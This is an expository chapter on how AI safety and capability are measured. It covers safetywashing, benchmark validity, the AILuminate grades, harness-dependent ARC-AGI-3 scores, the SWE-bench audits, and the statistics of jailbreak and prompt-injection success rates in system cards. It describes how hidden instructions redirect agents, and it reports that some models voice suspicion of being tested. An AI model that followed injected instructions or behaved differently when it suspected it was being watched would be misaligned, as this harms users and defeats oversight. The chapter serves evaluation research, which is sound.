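This is one of the clearest cases in which an easy, standard measure helped. Anyone can run AutoAttack, and the inventor of a defense can no longer get a good score by choosing a weak attack. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks to the leaderboard for deeper testing, especially where AutoAttack flags that a score may be too high.

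Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. AutoAttack's success is compatible with this, because AutoAttack can show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. Evaluations would still get worse if researchers stopped at AutoAttack when they would otherwise have tried a harder attack. By 2021 most recent evaluations relied on AutoAttack, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*. But the thirteen defences failed even though their inventors had run adaptive tests on them, so AutoAttack probably replaced bad tests more often than good ones.

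### "Safetywashing" and general ability

Language models have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because people mean different things by a safe model. They might mean one that refuses to help with a weapon, admits uncertainty or avoids stereotypes. A safety benchmark tests one such property with a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general capability. They took 26 chat models' results on twelve ability tests, such as maths problems and medical exam questions. After putting the results on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This capability score captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher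 means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Answers correctly despite stereotypes | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fill gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
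| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts people wrote to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and that around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer can raise its score on these safety benchmarks by training a bigger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

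A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. A popular measure of calibration, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In a simple yes-or-no version, a model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident but right only 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.10 because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure that counts only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.20.

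More capable models may be safer in some respects. If a bigger model repeats fewer medical myths, its users benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve truthfulness, but conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that scaling won't fix. That conclusion is about research effort and isn't a reason for buyers to ignore TruthfulQA. As they also say, a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have a correlation near zero.

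The correlations also depend on which models the researchers include. Arithmetic skill correlates strongly with height among children aged five to fifteen, but hardly at all within one class. The 26 models similarly covered a wide range, from very small to fairly large. In a later study, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) correlated a general knowledge test with one score from R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The correlation was 0.85 for their first nine models and 0.16 for twenty.

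### Do safety benchmarks measure one thing?

Researchers have since turned to construct validity, or whether a test measures the property it claims to. A 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, summarised in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), examined 445 articles that presented language-model benchmarks. Many had contested or unclear definitions of what they measured, and 27% included test items chosen for convenience. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely on a single exchange with the model, although people use these systems in long conversations and multi-step tasks.

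Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing often correlated only weakly. This doesn't prove that any of them is bad, since two teams can reasonably define "refusal" in different ways, but a buyer who sees only the label can't tell which definition a score uses.

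BBQ's accuracy score was a clearer failure. It is supposed to measure bias, but it ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. Ren and colleagues had warned about the same part of BBQ in 2024. BBQ's creators had presented it only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, yet Google DeepMind was reporting it as a safety metric. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

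Wang and colleagues found that a program can score 0.69 on R-Judge by answering "unsafe" every time. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), and R-Judge has π = 0.527. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this program, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

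They also compared 18 models on R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. This may explain the small model's first place. If so, AgentHarm counted incompetence as safety, which is the reverse of safetywashing.

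These findings are a problem for single ratings. HELM Safety, for example, averages five benchmarks into one number, which people commonly read as a measure of a model's safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). If the five measure different things, two models can get the same average with quite different weaknesses.

Studies of validity need checking too. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and call all their analyses exploratory. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, re-examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two models and found that its conclusions could be artifacts of implementation details that readers cannot see. None of their results passed every check.

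### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, set out to give AI systems safety ratings that non-specialists could compare. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang, Vanschoren and dozens of co-authors, 2025) introduced the first full version. It covers twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice, and gives each system one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. Software judges the systems' answers because paying people to read them all would be too expensive.

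MLCommons keeps about 12,000 official prompts secret and publishes a practice set of similar size. Developers can therefore train a model on prompts of the same kind but not on the exact test, whereas antivirus vendors could use the WildList to prepare their products for the exact test.

Most of the grades are relative. A system is graded Good if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as a reference made from existing models. Good therefore means roughly "about as safe as usual", and a buyer who takes it to mean "safe enough" has misread it. If the reference fails on 2% of the 12,000 prompts, a Good system could fail on anything from 1% to 3%, or up to 360 prompts. An Excellent grade requires a failure rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 prompts.

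Members' fees help fund MLCommons, and staff of Meta and Google DeepMind, which develop models of the kind the benchmark grades, helped write the paper. This resembles AMTSO, where antivirus vendors helped write the rules for testing their own products. Universities and other outsiders also take part, and the companies' engineers know how models fail, so the companies' involvement isn't only a drawback. The benchmark's first version used single exchanges and did not try to reproduce a determined attacker. It measures how a system answers hazardous requests, not the attack success rate that red teams report.

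### One model, two scores, one day

The next two cases concern tests of capability, and a high score on either doesn't mean that a model is hard to attack or safe to use. They are included because they show how developers choose among figures, and because OpenAI uses capability results to help decide which precautions a model needs.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what information it keeps between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's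 features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the new model's score as 99.9% in its opening text. A table compares this with 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote mentions the harness used for Astra's score, which was different from the standard one used for Sol. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage had repeated the uneven comparison.

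In July, before Astra's result was public, OpenAI published a serious argument for its harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI staff complained that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. With the settings OpenAI uses in its products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A customer who will use those settings may well care more about the higher score. The September table was flawed because it compared the new model with the helpful harness to the old model without it, even though OpenAI already knew how much difference the harness made. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both results with clear labels.

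Other figures in the announcement changed after it appeared. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of false claims, had gone from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some of the other changes favoured rivals. OpenAI said that it was correcting the numbers and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document did not give the number of test items. That number matters because a model with a true rate of 4.2% could easily score anywhere from about 2.4% to 6% by chance on 500 items, while the range would be much narrower on 5,000.

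### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported fault in real open-source software and runs hidden tests on its repair. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier set and kept 500. AI companies came to report scores on it routinely when launching models.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct repairs because a function had the wrong name. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without prior exposure, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.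 Every leading model the auditors checked could also reproduce parts of some problems or solutions, which suggests that these were in its training data.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while a panel of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The 80.3% score is higher than the share of sound tasks on either count, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. One possible reason is that some of the faulty tests accepted incomplete repairs.

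OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. Its coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in the analytics firm Artificial Analysis's index. But people outside the company found similar faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checked the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of it unsolvable and reports that the maintainers did not reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped the test in mid-June because some models copied the answer from a project's history. Dropping it raised Codex's index score from 65 to 76, above one of Anthropic's models at 73.

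The first withdrawal matched the sixth step of displacement, because OpenAI responded to the failure of one standard measure by recommending another. After the second withdrawal, it named no replacement and asked for new tests written by experienced developers. In February it had already called privately written tasks with human graders "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another coding test, DeepSWE.

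## Attack success rates in AI red teaming, 2023 to 2026

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, but a red team can try another approach when one fails. By the 1960s the American military was using the term "red team" for staff who played the Soviet Union in exercises, and it was later adopted in computer security. A red team could learn something useful by finding a single unguarded way in, without calculating a success rate.

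AI companies started in much the same way. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two of Anthropic's Claude models. The testers included crowdworkers, language models, and experts in fields such as national security. In October 2023 a US presidential order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities".

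Red teaming produces examples of failure, but it is hard to rank two models by their examples, so researchers increasingly report an attack success rate (ASR) instead. Automation encourages this because a program can launch thousands of attacks and count the results. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) that manual red teaming is slow, expensive and hard to repeat often, and they call ASR a standard metric across the literature.

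### How testers build the rate

The tester picks the goals, for instance 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse, and decides how many attempts to allow at each. The tester also chooses the system's settings, including the developer's standing instructions, any filters around the model, and the temperature, which controls how much the responses to the same request vary. A person or a program then judges whether each response counts as a success, and the tester combines the verdicts into one number.

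This last step can change the number greatly. Suppose a tester makes 10 attempts at each of 100 goals, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts (4%) succeed. The share of goals achieved is also 4% if all 40 successes came from the same four goals, but it is 40% if they came from 40 different goals. Despite the name, published attack success rates are usually the share of goals achieved.

Running the same test twice may give different results because the model's responses vary, so Srivastava and colleagues recommend averaging several runs. They also recommend using attacks that fit the application, such as attacks about banking for a bank's chatbot.

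### Comparing 0.89 with 0.31

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, give two conditions for comparing two attack success rates. The first is that the rates estimate comparable quantities. A medical researcher wouldn't compare two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one, however many patients took part. The second is that each rate is a valid measurement of the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

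One of their examples is a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreaking method and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that its own was more effective. (A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model comply with a request it should refuse.) Both methods were tested on the same model, but the study collected 392 responses per goal for its own method, eight under each of 49 settings, and only one per goal for the established method. A scoring program picked the most promising of the 392, and the goal counted as achieved if the judge accepted that response.

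If each response has a chance p of succeeding, and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one success in K responses is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance per response | 1 response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |

A method that works once in a hundred tries therefore scores 1% or 98%, depending on how the tester counts. It can be right to report 98% if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, or 1% if the attacker gets only one chance. The 0.89 and the 0.31 don't show which method is better, because the study gave the two methods different numbers of chances.

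Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the study on two versions of the model, Llama 2. The success rate for single responses stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with the temperature. A single-response rate of 20% can arise in different ways. If 20 of 100 goals always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% for both one response and the best of 49. If each goal instead has a 20% chance of success on each response, the single-response rate is still 20%, but almost every goal will succeed at least once in 49 responses. A higher temperature moved the model towards the second pattern by giving a small chance of success to many goals that previously had none.

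They also sent one Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak. When they sampled 50 responses to each request at a high temperature, at least one succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, a new method that gets 50 tries should have to beat sending the plain request 50 times to count as an advance.

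### Harmless goals and mistaken judges

Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Ten others came from a category on political activities. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category on two OpenAI models and treated this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests with the policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that it plainly allowed. A model that answered all ten would have looked very unsafe by this measure, although it might have broken the policy only once.

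The judge is another source of error. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If every goal gets one response, the rate that the tester should expect to report is

expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Suppose two systems have the same true attack success rate of 0.5. The rates for the judge in this table come from *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a page by Promptfoo, a company that makes red-teaming software. Promptfoo adapted the example from Chouldechova's team.

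| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system A the sum is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and for system B it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it makes more false alarms on B and misses more successes on A. Readers would wrongly conclude that B is less safe, and they would be more confident if told that the judge is 80% accurate.

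Judges treat systems differently. One research team noticed that its judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response, but rarely did so with other models. Other researchers have found that language models acting as judges favour their own output.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Rearranging the formula gives α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is 0.5 for both systems. But to learn those rates, the tester has to check a sample of verdicts by hand for each system, and few studies report doing this.

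False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If the true attack success rate is 0.5% and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the expected measured rate is 1.4%, and about two-thirds of the reported successes are false. When the attack's goal is an action, such as sending a file to a stranger, a program can check directly whether it happened, which is more reliable than a judge's assessment of a text.

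### What a test without failures proves

As models improve, tests more often find nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. She works at APIsec Research Labs, a security vendor's laboratory, and released the paper as a preprint in July. The mathematics is elementary, as she acknowledges, so readers can check it without relying on her or her employer.

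Suppose a model gives harmful responses at either a higher rate p₁ or a lower rate p₀. If n prompts produce no harmful response, the likelihood ratio is

((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 favours neither rate, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the lower one. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should put the chance of the higher one at 44% afterwards, so they have learned very little. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 458 prompts is enough for a ratio of 0.1, and the same person should lower the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 9%.

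Rarer harm requires more test prompts. Changing the odds between two possible harm rates tenfold takes about 4,600 prompts when the higher rate is 0.1%, and about 46,000 when it is 0.01%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test with no failures. Over a million such requests, it would give about 1,000 harmful responses.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. In real test sets, many prompts are variations on a few templates, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse others from the same template. Kaur suggests a rough correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. The evidence against a 1% rate then falls from a factor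 of about 14 to a factor of four. The test prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use. If they don't, even a very large test with no harmful responses places no limit on the harm rate outside the test.

Comparing two models takes more data than checking one. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

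Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, for example with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%. The calculation is right, but both results in this example are evidence of safety. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure suggests that the model's rate is lower, and a clean result suggests this more strongly. The failure would still show that the model can produce the harmful response, which no number of clean results could rule out.

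Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. If a team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so one failed campaign provides almost as much evidence as the 458 clean prompts. If the team would instead break 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67. Readers can't tell from an attack success rate alone which kind of team did the test. To find out, testers would have to try the same team on models already known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable, and almost no developer reports such a trial.

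These results are less certain if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

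Developers often leave out what readers need for these calculations. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, an older model, gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed comparison refusal on four of 328 prompts. But it had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those scored as more harmful. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with exact counts of both failures and trials.

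### One model, rates from 0% to 33%

The most detailed published rates are for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent may follow the hidden instruction instead of its user's. Developers report their results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers several tests that the company ran itself, partly with attacks and software from Gray Swan, a red-teaming firm. The table gives results with extended thinking on.

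| Test | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed set of 1,130 | 15 | 0.2% (first attempt) | 2.0% |
| Coding | Program trained against earlier models | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Coding, with filters | Same | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Computer use | Program trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
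| Web browser | Professional red teamers | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) |
| Web browser, all safeguards on | Same | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Anthropic reported all of these figures with the number of attempts and the safeguards in use, so a careful reader can tell what each one means. The two ways of counting can give results that move in opposite directions. When Anthropic turned on filters for another model, Mythos 5, in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios broken at least once rose from 8 to 11.

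Anthropic calls its coding test adaptive, but the attack program had learned from earlier models and did not adjust to Opus 5. This makes the test weaker than the adaptive attacks that broke many published defences for image classifiers. It also makes progress hard to judge, because the attacks may have been out of date. In the same test, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, the previous model, compared with 0.56% against Opus 5, and some of that improvement may have come from the older attacks. Anthropic warns that one rival's score on the Gray Swan benchmark isn't comparable with the others, because people had developed the benchmark's attacks partly on that rival's model.

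The Gray Swan benchmark gives every model the same attacks and the same number of attempts. An attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5, and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while its rivals' public services may have had some, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Anthropic. This is one of the better comparisons developers have published, though it covers only attacks that were already known.

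Two honestly reported attack success rates for the same model can differ widely. Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in its Chrome browser extension. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for the same model as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The two tests used different attacks and safeguards, and they also counted successes differently. The attacker in the browser test also had 100 attempts per environment, but Anthropic divided the successes by the number of attacks the model encountered. If each attack had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 100 attempts would break 76% of environments at least once. If the successes were concentrated in a few environments, the share could be as low as 1.4%.

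Attack success also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

OpenAI presents its results the other way round, as the share of attacks that fail. According to VentureBeat, its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in one section, with a robustness score against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, which reach the model through outside content. The scores differ by less than three percentage points, but 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded compared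 with 0.01% of direct ones, which is nearly 300 times as often. The 2.87% is comparable with Anthropic's 2.0% only if both tests used the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

### What companies and the press advertise

The most widely reported result from the Opus 5 card was that no attack succeeded in the browser test. The Decoder covered it under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By Kaur's reasoning, zero failures in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter. But Anthropic selected the scenarios, and each attacker had only ten attempts.

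ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as writing that the attack success rate "drops to ~0" with all of Anthropic's defences combined, including a mode of the coding tool Claude Code. But the zero in the system card comes from the browser test. In the coding test, the filters alone left a rate of 0.18%, which is fairly described as about zero, but an attacker with 200 attempts still broke one scenario in ten.

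Companies that sell protection against these attacks benefit from a high attack success rate (ASR), while developers benefit from a low one. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* advertises that its benchmark has "leading ASR on frontier models from every provider" and is the only one known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A high rate makes PromptArmor's attacks look strong and the danger look serious. Both may be true, and a test that finds weaknesses is more useful than one that finds none. But vendors and developers can each move the rate in their favor by choosing the number of attempts.

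Outside testers have started to publish comparisons. Gray Swan launched a public tracker in late 2026, with 17 benchmarks and private test items (Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*). iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against an open model from Nvidia. That gap is too large for any plausible judge error to explain. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. It also works with some of the companies it ranks, including Nvidia, whose model came last.

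Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top", which could happen if developers respond by making their models harder to attack. In December, Artificial Analysis combined five evaluations into one safety index (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index is meant to help decision-makers choose a model. It credits models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, so a model that refused everything would not rank first. But the total can hide different weaknesses, as HELM Safety's average can.

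### Theatre, or a way to track progress?

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. In the six exercises they studied, the organisers disagreed about what red teaming was for and often gave testers vague goals, such as finding harmful behaviour. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the subjects where harmful answers were easiest to get, so other risks may have gone untested. The organisers published examples of their findings in only three of the six exercises, and there was no standard for what to disclose.

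Spelda and Stritecky (2025) conclude in *Security practices in AI development* that AI companies' safety claims became acceptable because of the practices around testing, not because the tests could guarantee safety. A language model has too many possible conversations to test them all, just as a large program has too many possible paths. This is close to Herley's point that nobody can observe security, but a developer that finds and fixes a hundred weaknesses may still have made its model safer.

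The six exercises are now old, and Feffer's team knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose. As a remedy, the team proposed a list of questions for anyone who runs a red-teaming exercise, such as which version they tested, what resources the attackers had and which safeguards were on. Anthropic's July 2026 card answers most of these for prompt injection, but not the question of how much risk would be acceptable. Its prompt injection section reports that the model improved but doesn't give a rate that would have delayed the release.

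An attack success rate is probably best used to follow one product line under one protocol. Keeping the goals, attackers, number of attempts and judge the same makes many of the problems with comparing rates less serious. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attackers broke 81 of 129 scenarios with Opus 4.8 and 11 of 129 with Opus 5. That difference is far too large to be chance, and an engineer could reasonably conclude that Opus 5 resists those attacks better. A rise would be even easier to interpret, because an attack that used to fail and now works is a fault, whatever the overall rate means.

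*Red Teaming*, a 2024 abstract, argues that attack success rates generally shouldn't be compared across time, settings or systems. Keeping the protocol fixed only partly answers this objection, because the same judge's error rate can change when a new model writes in a different style. Developers may also train against the kind of attack they measure, which would lower the measured success rate without making other attacks harder.

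Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had reached or nearly reached the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had also saturated commonly used robustness tests, and describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The account of displacement does not predict this move towards stronger testing. The published rates don't show whether developers now spend less on human experts, so we can't tell from them whether the fifth step has happened here.

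## What red teaming and independent evaluation cost, and who pays, 2023 to 2026

A developer that releases models often has more reason to automate its attacks than to hire people to make them. Most of the cost of an automated test comes before its first use, when specialists write the tasks, set up the software and check the scoring. After that, testing another model costs little more than the computing time. Experts who attack a model by hand need less preparation, but the developer has to pay for their time again with every new model.

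Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack, gives its own cost figures for two automated tests in *When Success Rates Mislead*. One run of the first test, which involved a misused encryption scheme, cost $3.81 on average. One run of the second, in which the model had to work its way through a network, cost $40.18.

### When an automated test pays for itself

Suppose a developer builds a test from ten challenges at each of these prices and runs every challenge 50 times on each model. The 1,000 runs per model cost about $22,000. The other numbers in this example are invented. Building the test takes 150 expert days, examining one model by hand takes 60, and an expert costs $200 an hour, or $1,600 a day.

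| Models tested | Automated test | Examination by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $262,000 | $96,000 |
| 3 | $306,000 | $288,000 |
| 4 | $328,000 | $384,000 |
| 10 | $460,000 | $960,000 |

The test costs 240,000 to build and saves 74,000 on each model (96,000 − 22,000), so it breaks even after about 3.2 models, which in practice means the fourth. A developer that releases one model a year would reach its fourth model after three years, when the test would probably be out of date. A developer that releases ten a year would get there in about four months.

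Higher pay for experts moves the break-even point a little earlier. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) says that leading AI researchers in the private sector could earn nearly $1 million a year, or about $500 an hour. At that rate, the automated test is cheaper from the third model on, even though experts must also be paid to build it.

Expert work takes time as well as money. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a pilot in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 500 working days, or $800,000 at the lower rate. Ten examinations of this size a year would require three or four such teams working at once. A developer can run an automated test over a weekend, but waiting for the results of these examinations would delay every model's release by months.

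The table compares only costs, but the two methods also find different things. An expert can notice a kind of failure that nobody wrote a task for. Automated results may also not apply to new situations. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the settings tested. But a manager approving ten releases can see the $500,000 saving immediately and may never learn what the experts would have found.

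### Why automated tests become more expensive

Irregular stopped the cheaper challenge after 100 steps and the more expensive one after 1,000, and says this partly explains the difference in cost. Models eventually solve the easy challenges, so testers have to replace them with longer ones. If the developer in the example replaced its ten cheap challenges with ten that cost $400 a run, testing one model would cost about $220,000. That is more than twice the price of the experts, so automating the test would never save money.

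Prices are falling, and Irregular warns that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. But the newest models can get better results by using more computing, and a tester who wants to know what they can do has to pay for that computing.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates how much of the improvement on three benchmarks is associated with higher running costs. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best scores rose 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost, and progress had levelled off among models under a fixed cost. The best scores rose only 12% faster than adjusted scores on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME, a mathematics competition. The adjustment removes everything correlated with cost, so it doesn't prove that the extra spending caused the higher scores.

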